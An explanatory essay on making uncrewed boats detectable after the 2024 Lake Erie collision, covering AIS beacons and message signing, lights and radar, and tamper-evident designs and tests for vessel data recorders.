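On the evening of 10 August 2024, an uncrewed research boat operated by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, was about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The boat, a SeaTrac SP-48, was 15.7 feet long and shaped like a surfboard. It was in "adapted hold" mode, returning to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius. Its remote pilot was working from home, and its navigation cameras were off. At about 19:12, a 45-foot motor yacht ran over it at about 20 knots. According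 to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026), the yacht heeled so abruptly that its operator fell to the deck, but he reached the throttles and stopped the engines. He had minor injuries. The uncrewed boat, worth about $186,000, was a total loss, and the yacht needed about $100,000 of repairs.

The NTSB published its findings on 27 October 2026. Only about a foot of the uncrewed boat's hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves, and its fibreglass probably reflected little radar energy. The boat had no way to sound a warning. It could not assess traffic by itself, and the pilot's passive monitoring was not enough in an area that pleasure boats use regularly. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports the investigators' conclusion that this combination effectively left the boat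 without a proper lookout.

By a rough calculation, the yacht's operator had little chance of seeing the hull in time. From 500 metres away, a hull one foot high spans about two arcminutes, only twice the finest detail a normal eye can resolve. The yacht covered that distance in 49 seconds, and waves would have hidden the hull part of the time.

Accounts of the AIS finding differ. The Maritime Executive reports that AIS would have revealed the uncrewed boat's position, while Schuler reports that the AIS sets typical of pleasure boats in the area were unlikely to detect it. Both may be right if the boat was transmitting and few yachts there had a receiver running. The yacht in the accident did not have one running. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports that the yacht's radar mast was down and its operator was not monitoring the plotter or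 the VHF radio. US rules did not require a yacht of that size to have AIS, radar or a plotter switched on.

A better beacon alone would probably not have prevented this collision, but a mast with a flag or a bright light might have, as might an attentive pilot with working cameras. A yacht travelling at 20 knots covers one nautical mile in three minutes, and even at two knots a boat can move 185 metres in that time.

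The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the Coast Guard to set national standards for the visibility and collision avoidance of uncrewed vessels and put them into federal regulations. It asked NOAA to require that other boaters can detect its craft, to test detectability against the traffic each craft is likely to meet, and to match remote monitoring to each craft's actual autonomy, mode and location. It asked SeaTrac to make the SP-48 easier to see, as far as practicable. A manual that NOAA (2025) issued after the collision already lists managing operational risk among its objectives, so the testing recommendation is probably the most useful of the three made to NOAA, because a test could show that a craft is too hard to detect.

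None of this binds the Coast Guard, which has been slow to issue guidance. Swanson quotes the NTSB's finding that the agency drafted a circular on best practices for uncrewed vessels in September 2020 and had an instruction on the subject in draft from July 2021. It had published neither by October 2026.

*Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, published by CHIRP, a confidential incident-reporting scheme, describes a case similar to the one on Lake Erie. A workboat near a wind farm was heading into the sun's reflection when it hit a low uncrewed craft. The craft sank at once, and the workboat needed significant repairs.

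### What a beacon should convey

A skipper who does have a receiver needs more than a dot on the chart.

| Information | Why others need it | What AIS offers today |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | To call the boat and trace its owner | A nine-digit radio identity number, a name and a call sign |
| Position, course and speed | To keep clear | Yes |
| Nobody on board | A hail may go unanswered, and a capsized boat has no one to rescue | No standard field |
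| Mode of control | To know whether a person is steering | No standard field |
| A contact who can act | To have the boat moved or stopped | None, except through a register |
| Fallback state | To know why it has stopped and what it will do next | Partly, through statuses such as "at anchor" and "not under command" |

The last row applies only to Class A sets, which large ships carry. Small craft usually have the cheaper Class B, whose position reports have no status field. Many Class B sets also report only every 30 seconds while under way, so a boat at 20 knots covers 309 metres between reports.

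Even a low antenna gives plenty of warning to anyone who is listening. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) gives the range of VHF coverage for coast stations, in nautical miles, as 2.5 × (√H + √h), where H and h are the two antenna heights in metres. Antennas at one metre and four metres would have a range of 7.5 nautical miles, which is more than 20 minutes of warning at the yacht's speed, though a weak transmitter would have a shorter range.

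The missing fields need only 54 bits, and the shortest AIS message for custom data holds 96. One bit can mark the boat as uncrewed, two can give the mode of control, four the fallback state, 30 the identity number of the control centre and 17 the time of day in seconds. The difficulty is agreeing on a format, because a display that does not recognise it will show nothing. Until there is a standard, an owner can mark the boat as uncrewed in the 20-character name field, which any AIS display can show (for example, "UNCREWED SURVEY 3").

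A contact person is useful only if they can move the vessel. Section 18.2.3 of the MASS Code calls for remote control stations to be able to communicate through the vessel, so a skipper who calls it by VHF should reach the station. If the link to the station fails, the vessel should answer with a recording that gives its fallback state and a telephone number.

### Who must carry AIS, and how it can be false

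SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. The survey boat, like most uncrewed craft, is far below these limits, so any duty to transmit has to come from national rules such as Canada's.

AIS data can be false in three ways. A forged satellite navigation signal may cause the boat to broadcast the wrong position. An owner may enter another ship's identity number. Or a stranger with a transmitter may broadcast reports for a ship that is elsewhere or does not exist. Because AIS reports carry no proof of origin, a receiver cannot distinguish these reports from real ones.

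Digital signatures would stop an outsider from forging a vessel's identification messages and make it harder for an owner to use another ship's identity. They would not protect against forged satellite signals, because the boat would sign the false position as if it were correct.

### Fitting a signature into AIS

An AIS position report contains 168 bits, and a common elliptic-curve signature takes 512. AIS divides each minute into 2,250 time slots on each of two channels. A position report fills one slot, and sending the signature in a separate message would take three more. A ship doing less than 14 knots reports every ten seconds, so 750 such ships would fill all 4,500 slots. If every report had its own signature, 187 ships would fill them. When slots run short, AIS reuses those of distant ships, so the system would keep working, but over a shorter range.

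Delayed key release, which Galileo uses for its navigation messages, takes less room. The boat hashes a random key to get a second key, repeats this to build a chain, and then uses the keys in reverse order. In minute 57 it sends a short authentication code made with key 57, and it releases key 57 a minute later. Receivers hash the released key and check that the result is key 56, which they already have. A forger gets each key too late to use it. Each receiver needs a roughly correct clock, and it needs one ordinary signature to trust the start of the chain.

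A 16-byte key and an eight-byte code together fit into two slots. If the boat sends them once a minute to cover all six of its reports, it uses eight slots a minute, compared with 24 if it signs each report. One ordinary signature a minute for the same six reports would take nine slots, and receivers would not have to wait for a key. Most of the saving therefore comes from covering several reports at once. But a receiver that misses one of the six reports cannot check the rest.

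Delayed keys have a stronger advantage if elliptic-curve signatures have to be replaced with post-quantum ones. The longest AIS message for custom data holds 121 bytes, so a 4,627-byte post-quantum signature would need 39 messages. With delayed keys, the boat has to send such a signature only occasionally, to start a new chain.

Both schemes produce a result a minute or two late, by which time a boat at 20 knots has moved between 600 metres and 1.2 kilometres. That is soon enough for a harbour master who wants to know whose boat is lying off the entrance, but too late for a ship that has to avoid the boat. An approaching ship should treat an unsigned contact as real until radar or a lookout shows otherwise.

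### What the 2026 rules on VDES change

VDES combines AIS with a channel for custom messages and two faster data links, one between ships and shore and one by satellite. The link to shore can reach about 300,000 bits per second, compared with 9,600 for AIS, so even the 4,627-byte signature would take about an eighth of a second. A ship could sign every report, and receivers would not have to wait for keys. But the sending and receiving ships both need new equipment, whereas existing AIS sets could carry batched signatures or delayed keys, with new software to check them.

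On 21 May 2026 the IMO adopted two resolutions on VDES together with amendments to SOLAS. The amendments allow ships to carry VDES in place of AIS from 1 January 2028, unless enough governments object by 1 July 2027. Resolution MSC.593(111) sets performance standards for the equipment. Under section 7.2, VDES should be able to verify a digital signature, to confirm who sent the data and that nobody has altered them. It should also be able to provide "authentication of AIS messages".

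That requirement applies to the equipment and does not oblige any ship to sign. The resolution also does not specify a signature scheme or who issues the keys. A flag state could certify that a public key belongs to a particular identity number, but every other ship would then need a way to check certificates from every flag state.

Resolution MSC.592(111) also states that the additional functions of VDES are neither equivalent to AIS nor a substitute for it, so a ship that sends signed positions over the faster links must still broadcast unsigned ones over AIS. The standard gives AIS reports the highest priority and lets users switch off the other parts of VDES separately. Most ships will therefore probably receive a mixture of signed and unsigned reports for a long time, and displays should mark which reports are signed.

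### What aerial drones broadcast

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem earlier. A rule the US Federal Aviation Administration published in 2021 requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position by short-range radio.

| Information | US drone with built-in remote identification | AIS (Class A) | A beacon for the survey boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number or temporary session number | Radio identity number | Radio identity number |
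| Position | Latitude, longitude and altitude | Latitude and longitude | The same, with a warning if in doubt |
| Movement | Velocity | Course, speed and heading | The same |
| Controller | Live position of the control station | None | Number of the centre and a way to call it |
| Time | Full time mark | Second within the minute | Full time |
| Trouble | Emergency flag | Navigational status | Named fallback state |
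| Crew | None, by definition | No standard field | "Uncrewed" flag |
| Interval | One second | Two seconds to three minutes | Ten seconds or less under way |

The controller's row should be different for a boat than for a drone. A drone pilot usually stands close to the drone, so a police officer who knows the pilot's position can walk over. The survey boat's operator may be in another country, so a skipper on a collision course gains nothing from knowing the operator's position and would find a radio contact more useful.

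The session number changes from one flight to the next, and only the authorities can link it to an owner. It is worth copying for boats whose owners fear theft, provided that the broadcast still includes a working contact. Like AIS, the drone rule does not require a signature, so it identifies only owners who obey it.

### Lights, markings and radar

International collision rules require a powered boat under 12 metres to show lights at night, typically a white light visible for two miles and red and green sidelights visible for one. The rules have no signal that means "uncrewed". Two red lights, one above the other, mean "not under command", a signal for a vessel that exceptional circumstances have left unable to manoeuvre. Showing them permanently would therefore be wrong, though some owners may be tempted to. The survey boat should show them only when its engine or steering has failed.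 The rules exempt boats under 12 metres from showing this signal, but an uncrewed one should show it in that case anyway.

By day, height matters most for visibility. A flag half a metre high on a two-metre mast stands clear of three-foot waves, and in theory a sharp-eyed lookout can just make it out from nearly a mile away. But the mast adds weight and wind resistance, a real drawback on a small solar-powered boat.

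Small boats are hard to find by radar whether or not they have a crew. NTSB's *Collision between US Coast Guard Cutter Winslow Griesser and Center-console Boat Desakata* (2023) listed this as a safety issue, together with poor lookouts on both vessels. A simple remedy is a reflector of three triangular metal plates at right angles, which send a radar pulse back the way it came. Its apparent area on radar is 4πa⁴/3λ², where a is the length of the short edges and λ the wavelength. At the common wavelength of 3.2 centimetres, 15-centimetre edges give about two square metres and 30-centimetre edges give 33. Doubling the edge makes the echo 16 times stronger, which at best doubles the range of detection. Waves will still hide a reflector at deck level, so it should be mounted on the mast.

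Markings have to identify an uncrewed vessel even when its other systems have failed. CHIRP warns that a damaged uncrewed craft may move unpredictably or contain live electrical systems, so approaching it can be dangerous for anyone who does not know the design. Both sides of the hull should carry the boat's name, the word "uncrewed", a telephone number and a warning of any such hazard. An underwater vehicle needs the same label and a flashing light for when it surfaces. While it is submerged, its support ship has to warn others.

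The US Navigation Safety Advisory Council drafted a resolution on unmanned vessels in 2011 and another on AIS carriage and best practices in 2012, according to USCG Proceedings, the Coast Guard's journal. After a meeting in December 2013, it called for guidance with recommendations for visual and electronic identification. Its later Resolution 16-01, *Unmanned Maritime Systems Best Practices*, was more cautious than Rolls-Royce's plans at the time for remote and autonomous ships, according to Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Unmanned Maritime Systems (UMS)*. The council could only advise, and a decade later the NTSB still found no industry-wide standard for making these craft perceptible in US waters.

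### Telling the port in advance

Only those within range can receive a beacon's signal, and only once the boat is there. Port authorities need to know earlier so that they can warn other traffic or ask the operator to choose a different day. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reported on 1 July that the Coast Guard had identified several uncrewed operations in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports. The notice said that nobody had coordinated these operations with the local Captain of the Port, the officer responsible for safety there.

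The notice "strongly recommends" that operators notify this officer as early as practicable and contact the nearest command centre. For the information to provide, it refers them to *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations*, a U.S. Coast Guard instruction that helps local commanders evaluate such operations. The notice warns that uncoordinated operations may be a hazardous condition, but it mentions no accident and does not say how many vessels there were or whether they were transmitting AIS.

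Advance notice and beacons are most useful together. If the port's receiver picks up an uncrewed boat that is not on the port's list, an officer can call the contact in the broadcast. If a listed boat is silent, its beacon may have failed. The Coast Guard's command centres already look for anything out of place. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) describes how the agency's six uncrewed craft collect data on normal traffic, which helps watchstanders spot a disabled vessel drifting towards shoals. They could spot it sooner if the vessel broadcast its fallback state.

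### Reasons to stay silent

Some owners have good reasons not to broadcast, most commonly the risk of theft. Shore stations and satellites pass AIS reports to public websites, so a thief anywhere can find an unattended boat full of instruments. A temporary identity number hides the boat's owner but not its position. But a silent boat is harder to recover if it is stolen, and a collision can also destroy a boat, as the one on Lake Erie did. In busy water, owners should broadcast because the risk of collision matters more than the risk of theft.

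Identification may not stop a foreign state from seizing an uncrewed vessel. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship took a US underwater glider from the South China Sea. Beijing described it as an unidentified device that might have endangered shipping, while US officials said it was clearly marked as American property. If the US officials were right, the markings did not prevent the seizure. They may have made it easier to recover the glider, which China returned within a week, but diplomatic pressure explains its return at least as well.

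Navies have the strongest case for not broadcasting, since a patrol that reveals its position is of little use. The MASS Code excludes warships, and SOLAS allows ships not to broadcast where international agreements, rules or standards protect navigational information. But secrecy is rarely useful on a ferry route in peacetime. The US Navy began to transmit AIS in busy waters after two of its destroyers had fatal collisions in 2017. An uncrewed naval boat has more reason to do so, because it has no lookouts on board.

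A workable compromise is a silent mode with limits. The boat would enter it only in zones its owner has marked as quiet, for a fixed time, and with its own lookout working. It would start transmitting again when another vessel came within, say, two nautical miles, unless a naval mission ruled this out.

### A specification and its tests

These requirements suit the survey boat, and the figures are illustrative. Skippers who take part should know that a test is under way but not where the survey boat is, and a safety boat should be ready to warn them to keep clear.

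| Requirement | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Others can see the boat | Ask ten skippers to cross the area at 20 knots in one-metre waves, by day and by night | Each reports the boat from at least 500 metres away |
| Radar can detect it | Approach with an ordinary small-craft radar in the same waves | The boat appears on eight sweeps out of ten at one nautical mile |
| The boat does not depend on being noticed | Steer a remotely controlled target boat at it, with the target's AIS off | The survey boat sounds a warning and moves clear |
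| The beacon gives the true state | Put the boat into each mode of control and each fallback state | The broadcast changes within ten seconds |
| The contact can act | Call by radio and telephone at 20 random times in a week | Someone who can steer or stop the boat answers within 30 seconds |
| The boat answers without its link | Cut the link and call by radio | A recording gives the fallback state and a telephone number |
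| Beacon and lights have their own power | Switch off the main supply | Both work for 24 hours |
| Forged reports stand out | Alter one signed report, and replay another after an hour | A test receiver marks both as unverified |
| A doubtful position carries a warning | Feed a false satellite signal into the receiver by cable | The broadcast marks the position as doubtful within 20 seconds |
| Silence has limits | Order silent mode in a shipping lane, then in a quiet zone | The boat refuses the first order, and ends the second silence on time |
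| Markings work without power | Ask a stranger to read the hull by torchlight from ten metres | The stranger can give the name, the number to call and the hazards |
| The port knows in advance | Compare a month of voyages with the port's list | Every voyage is on the list before departure |

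## How can a vessel's records show that they have been altered?

Suppose the survey boat hits a yacht. The owner says the operator ordered a turn in good time, but the software supplier says the order never arrived. The boat's records could settle the dispute, but only if neither company can change them without being detected.

### Proof, resistance and evidence

A tamper-proof record is one that nobody can alter. A tamper-resistant record is hard to alter, for example because it sits in a locked steel case. A tamper-evident record may be easy to alter, but the change shows afterwards, like a tear in a paper seal.

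Cryptography can make a record tamper-evident, but no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*). Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot overwrite what it has written, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout, although someone could still throw the disc overboard.

Maritime rules use "tamper-proof" loosely. *Raising the Standard of Maritime Voyage Data Recorder Security* (Hopcraft, Harish and colleagues, 2023) reports that the standards for ships' recorders use the term without defining it. Several other standards do define it, but their definition covers only interference by electromagnetic signals from common electronic devices. A recorder could meet that definition and still let someone edit its files from a USB stick. Section 18.2.2 of the MASS Code calls for a remote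 operations centre to keep its data in "reliable and tamper-proof storage", but the code doesn't define the term either. A workable reading is storage that resists alteration and reveals any that occurs.

### What a ship's recorder survives

SOLAS requires passenger ships, and cargo ships above 3,000 gross tonnage, to carry a voyage data recorder, the marine equivalent of an aircraft's black box. IMO's *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012) calls for three copies of the data.

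| Copy | Protection | Data it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capsule | Withstands fire, shock, penetration and deep-sea pressure | The last 48 hours, readable for at least two years |
| Float-free capsule | Floats off a sinking ship and transmits a homing signal | The last 48 hours, readable for at least six months |
| Long-term unit | Sits inside the ship, within easy reach | The last 30 days |

This design protects the data well against fire and sinking. The standard also states that, as far as is practical, nobody should be able to manipulate the data, and that the recorder should log any attempt. But it does not specify how to achieve this, and security researchers have shown that some recorders do not meet these criteria.

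The security company IOActive (2015) published research on one recorder, the Furuno VR-3000. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could read, change or delete radar images, navigation data and audio. Furuno no longer sold the model by then. The company said it had released a software update (CERT/CC, *Furuno Affected*, 2015).

Hopcraft and colleagues found similar problems in another recorder, which came from a major manufacturer and complied with the relevant standards. Its operating system had received no security updates since 2020, and three of its five user accounts had blank passwords. The team could alter the stored navigation data, including positions, and then reset the files' dates, which left no trace of the change. *Investigating the Security and Accessibility of Voyage Data Recorder Data* (Vineetha Harish, Tam and Jones, 2023) concludes that an insider with little or no computing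 knowledge might be able to compromise a recorder with a malicious USB device. Tests of single devices cannot show how common these faults are at sea, but they do show that a certificate of compliance does not guarantee that a recorder is secure against tampering.

The rules have changed little on this point. According to Lloyd's Register, new bulk carriers and container ships of 3,000 gross tonnage and above have had to carry an electronic inclinometer since January 2026, so that the recorder captures the ship's roll. ABS's *NCSR 13 Brief* (2026) lists recorder standards among the topics of an IMO sub-committee meeting in June. The MASS Code still refers designers to the 2012 standard and to the technical standard that Hopcraft and colleagues criticised. That technical standard requires tools or keys to access every part of the recorder except the data port.

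The 2012 standard also assumes a crew. If the ship's power fails, the recorder only has to keep recording sound on the bridge, for two hours. On an uncrewed vessel, it would record an empty room or nothing at all, just when investigators most need to know what the software was doing. The reserve battery should instead power the recording of orders, sensor data and decisions.

Hopcraft and colleagues suggest a separate device that hashes the data on their way into the recorder and stores the hashes beside the data. That would catch a forger who changed the data but not the hashes. But anyone who can change the data can probably also replace the hashes, so the hashes need further protection.

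### Chaining the entries

If the survey boat writes ten 200-byte entries a second, it will produce 25.92 million entries over 30 days, the minimum period in the MASS Code. That is about 5.2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

A hash chain ties these entries together. The boat hashes each new entry, m_i, together with the hash of everything before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i)

Suppose a toy log starts with the value 5 and makes each new hash by multiplying the last one by 10, adding the new entry and keeping the remainder after division by 97. If the boat records headings of 90, 120 and 45 degrees, the hashes are 43, 65 and 16. If someone later changes the first heading to 91, the hashes become 44, 75 and 19, so changing the first entry also changes the last hash. A real log would use a procedure such as SHA-256, because with the toy rule anyone could find other headings that also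 give a last hash of 16.

One weakness of the hash chain is that someone who can write to the memory card can change an entry and then recalculate every later hash. An ordinary laptop can compute a million hashes a second, which is enough to rebuild the whole month's chain in 26 seconds.

Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the owner removes the last ten minutes before the collision, 6,000 entries disappear, but the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genetic design, explains that such a log is indistinguishable from one that was always shorter. To detect the deletion, the checker needs the latest hash and the number of entries, both stored somewhere the owner cannot reach.

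### Keys that the boat erases

Schneier and Kelsey's method protects the entries that a boat wrote before an intruder took it over. The boat begins with a random secret key and sends an encrypted copy to a trusted computer ashore. For each entry, the boat extends the hash chain and uses the current key to make an authentication code for the new hash. It then hashes that key to get the next one and erases the old key.

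An intruder who takes over the boat at entry 5,000,000 finds only the key for entry 5,000,001. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, the intruder cannot make a valid code for any earlier entry. The trusted computer ashore still has the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check every code. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2003) precisely defines this protection of earlier entries, gives constructions with proofs of security, and applies them to logs on computers that intruders may break into.

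The intruder can still delete entries. Deletions from the middle of the log are detectable because the remaining keys no longer follow one another. To make a missing end detectable too, Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a final entry when it closes the log properly, which an intruder cannot forge for an earlier moment. But a boat that sinks or loses power writes no final entry, so someone can delete the end of the log and blame a power failure.

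The method also depends on erasing the key completely. Flash memory often keeps old copies of data that a program has overwritten, so the key should stay in working memory or in a security chip that can destroy it. If a power cut wipes the key, the boat can start a new log with a new first key and copy the old log's last hash into the new log's first entry.

Whoever holds the first key can forge the entire log, because all the later keys are derived from it. The boat's owner should therefore not hold it, since the owner is almost always a party to the dispute after a collision. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which covers audit trails for AI agents, makes a similar criticism of Amazon's log service for cloud computing. The service protects its logs with hashes but requires users to trust Amazon, which doesn't help in a dispute with Amazon. Digital signatures avoid this problem because a checker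 needs only the public key.

### Short proofs from a hash tree

Checking a hash chain takes a lot of data. To prove that one order belongs to a log with a known final hash, the boat has to supply a hash for every later entry. For a typical order in the 30-day log, that is about 13 million hashes of 32 bytes each, or 415 megabytes. Sending them over a satellite link at 100,000 bits per second would take more than nine hours.

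A hash tree shortens this to a fraction of a second. With four entries, the boat hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the boat sends the hash of entry 4 and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The investigator hashes entry 3, combines it with these two in the right order, and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 25.92 million lies between 2^24 and 2^25, a proof for any entry in the 30-day log needs at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

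In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a hash-tree log and tested it with 80 million entries. Their proofs took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. A single processor core handled 1,750 entries a second, 175 times the rate the survey boat needs. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) applies hash trees to small networked devices, with the root of the tree stored in a trusted place away from the device.

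Crosby and Wallach's design can also prove that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added and nothing else changed. Without this proof, a dishonest owner could keep two versions, each internally consistent, and show one to the insurer and the other to the investigator. A recorder has to overwrite entries once they are more than 30 days old, and the design lets it prove that it deleted only what the agreed rule allows. That rule should go by age, not by free space, or an intruder could flood the recorder with junk entries until it overwrote the record of a collision.

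### Fingerprints that others hold

None of this works if the owner controls both the log and everything needed to check it. To fix this, the vessel can regularly send the root of the tree, which serves as a fingerprint of the log so far, to someone independent ashore. A message with the vessel's number, the time, the count of entries, the 32-byte root and a signature takes about 120 bytes. One message a minute adds up to 5.2 megabytes a month, a thousandth of the size of the log. An underwater vehicle on a link of 100 bits per second could send a 40-byte version in just over three seconds, so it might send one every ten minutes.

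Several recent designs for robots and AI agents rely on outside checks. *Traceable World State* (2026), a framework for recording what a robot knows about its surroundings, needs an outside check to detect that someone has replaced the whole log. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots that a language model controls, sends its latest hash to a trusted service or signs it at intervals. The longer the interval, the more recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. *AuthGuard-R* suggests a check after every privileged action in high-risk uses, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. The survey boat could send a hash every minute, and an extra one whenever somebody changes a geofence or switches off a safeguard.

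The holder should answer each fingerprint with a signed receipt that contains a random number, and the boat should write the receipt into its log. An entry that includes the receipt must have been written after the holder issued it, and nobody can add an entry to a fingerprint that the holder already has. Entries between one receipt and the next fingerprint must therefore have been written in that minute, even if false GNSS signals have set the boat's clock wrong.

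An insurer, a classification society or the flag state could hold the fingerprints. Two holders are better than one, provided they compare the fingerprints they receive. They do not need to see the log, and the fingerprints reveal practically nothing about its contents. But the holders do have to check, because, as Crosby and Wallach stress, tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

Boats that work together can also record the latest hashes (digital fingerprints) of each other's logs in their own, a method Schneier and Kelsey describe for machines. A forger would then have to alter the logs of several boats. A fleet beyond satellite coverage could exchange the hashes by short-range radio. If one owner controls the whole fleet, though, that owner could alter every log, so this doesn't replace having an outside party hold the hashes.

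### What to record

Sound cryptography does not help investigators if the important entry is missing from the log. The VICAR 602's anti-collision system and the Lake Erie boat's cameras were both off at the time of their collisions. Investigators need to know who turned such systems off, when, and with whose approval.

| Subject | What the boat should record | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
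| Orders | The full signed order, and whether the boat accepted or refused it | Did the order to turn arrive in time? |
| Sensor data | Readings from each sensor, and the position the software calculated from them | Was the yacht on radar? |
| Software | The version and hash of every program, machine-learned model and settings file | Which model was steering that day? |
| Automated decisions | The objects detected, the courses considered and the course chosen | Did the boat detect the yacht and misjudge it, or miss it? |
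| Overrides | Who intervened, and when the rudder and engine responded | Was the operator late, or the boat? |
| Changes to safeguards | New zones, new keys, silent periods and protections switched off | Who turned off the cameras? |
| Condition | Faults, fallback states, gaps in contact and the source of the time | Had the boat left its operational envelope? |

The 2012 standard for recorders covers part of this. Recorders should store rudder and engine orders with the response to each, the control station in use, radar and chart displays, alarms and all AIS data. The standard does not mention decisions by software, but the MASS Code adds them. Under section 9.10, the data should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operations and automated decisions. The ship should keep the data for at least 30 days, protect them during an incident,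 and make them available to the flag state and to investigators on request. The section also applies the SOLAS rule on recorders to all MASS, apparently including cargo ships that would otherwise be too small to need a recorder.

Video is too large for 200-byte log entries. One camera at 2 million bits per second produces 648 gigabytes in 30 days. The boat can store each minute of video as a separate file and put only the file's hash in the log, which adds 43,200 entries a month. If the owner later produces an edited clip, its hash will not match the one in the log.

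The centre ashore has to keep records too, since 18.2.2 covers the data it uses, produces, sends and receives. These should include exactly what was on the operator's screen. Comparing the centre's log with the boat's can also reveal missing entries. If the centre's log contains order 4,182 and the boat's does not, either the order got lost on the way or somebody removed it from the boat's log. The signed receipt for the order, if there is one, shows which happened.

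Thirty days of records won't cover a six-week voyage, or cable damage that the owner notices two months later. Hopcraft and colleagues mention cases in which crews failed to save the data by hand after an incident. An uncrewed vessel has nobody on board to do this, so its recorder should automatically lock the data from the surrounding hours after a hard impact, an emergency stop or entry into a fallback state.

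### When an unaltered log misleads

A log preserves false data, such as a forged GNSS position, just as it preserves true data. *Cybersecurity risk assessment of VDR* ranks false information among the attacks that need special attention, and the unit that collects sensor data among the recorder's weakest parts. Investigators can later expose a false track if the log holds the raw radar echoes and the speeds from the Doppler speed log as well as the final calculated position.

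Log entries written after a takeover are weak evidence, because the intruder can make the boat record anything and give each entry a valid code. A second, simpler recorder reduces this problem. It could run on the independent safety controller, take its readings directly from the rudder and engine, and accept no commands from the autonomy software. If the main log shows the rudder amidships while the second recorder shows it hard over, investigators know which entries to examine. They also need to establish when the intrusion began, which is often difficult.

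The outside check is weaker when a boat loses contact. A boat that is out of contact for six hours writes 216,000 entries before it can send another fingerprint. The erased keys still protect those entries from an intruder who arrives later, but they don't protect the most recent ones from deletion. An attacker can also create such a gap by jamming the link. The boat should keep making a fingerprint every minute, store the fingerprints on both recorders, and send them all when contact returns. A fingerprint that does not match its entries is then strong evidence of tampering, though a gap in the fingerprints proves little.

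When a neural network makes a decision, the log may not show why. It may show, for example, that the camera software classified a kayak as a wave with 93% confidence, but not what led to the error. If the log contains the exact image, the model version and the settings, investigators can run the decision again ashore. They can then change one thing at a time, such as removing the sun's glare from the image, and see whether the software detects the kayak. This may reveal what the network is sensitive to, though not necessarily what its designers should have done. *Traceable World State* reports a successful test of such replay, in which the same operations in the same order gave the same result. A neural network's replay may not match exactly, because some processors add numbers in a varying order, which slightly changes the rounding. The boat should therefore also record the network's original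 output, so that investigators can tell whether the replay is faithful. If a language model on board gives a written reason for its choice, the log should include that text too, but investigators should treat it only as another output, since the stated reason may not be the real cause.

### Who may read the log

The 2012 standard gives recorder data to the flag state and the shipowner, and the MASS Code gives logged data to the flag state and investigators. Neither mentions the yacht's owner or the software supplier. The owner and supplier each have a fair claim to some of the data, but not all, because a survey boat's log may reveal a client's pipeline, and recordings from the centre may contain private conversations.

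Schneier and Kelsey's scheme encrypts each entry under its own key, which depends on the type of entry, so the trusted computer can release the keys for rudder orders and withhold those for survey data. The reader can check that the entries are genuine but cannot change them. A hash tree also lets an owner disclose a single order with an 800-byte proof and keep the rest private. Each entry should include a random number, or someone could guess a short neighbouring entry by trying all the likely values against its hash.

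Hopcraft and colleagues suggest splitting the decryption key between the manufacturer and the shipping company. This prevents either from reading the data alone, but it also lets either one block an investigation by refusing to cooperate or going out of business. It would be safer to split the key among the owner, the supplier and the investigating authority, so that any two can open the log. The supplier should also deposit each version of its model with an independent holder, because an investigator cannot replay a decision without the model that made it. Suppliers may object that this exposes trade secrets, but releasing the model only to the investigating authority, and only after an accident, seems a reasonable answer.

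### A specification and its tests

*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), which concerns AI systems that probe computers for weaknesses, proposes a set of tests for logs. Testers remove, alter and reorder records, substitute evidence, cut off the end of the log and rebuild the whole chain. The checker must detect every change, but it can detect a complete rebuild only if somebody outside holds a fingerprint of the original chain. The table below adapts these tests to the survey boat and adds others. Testers should tamper only with copies of the log.

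| Requirement | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Changed entries show | Alter one entry, remove another and swap two more | The checker finds every change and names the first bad entry |
| A missing end shows | Delete the last ten minutes | The checker reports how many entries the outside holder can prove are missing |
| A rebuilt log shows | Change one heading and recalculate the whole log | The result does not match the holder's fingerprints |
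| The owner cannot rewrite history alone | Give the testers every key that the owner holds | They cannot produce a false log that passes |
| The boat erases old keys | Copy all its memory during a voyage and search for earlier keys | The testers find none |
| Proofs are short | Request proofs for 1,000 random entries from a 30-day log | Every proof is correct and has no more than 25 hashes |
| The record survives a power cut | Cut the main power at full speed | Orders, sensor data and decisions continue for two hours, and the checker does not mistake a half-written entry for tampering |
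| Junk cannot push out old data | Send the recorder 100 times the normal data for a day | It keeps the full 30 days and raises an alarm |
| The recorder saves an incident by itself | Strike the hull, then run the boat for 40 days | The hours around the blow are still there |
| The second recorder is independent | Make the autonomy software report a false rudder angle | The second recorder shows the true angle |
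| The boat protects its log without contact | Block the link for six hours, then restore it | All the stored fingerprints arrive and match the log |
| Both ends agree | Compare 1,000 orders in the logs of the boat and the centre | Each order is in both, or a recorded gap in contact explains its absence |
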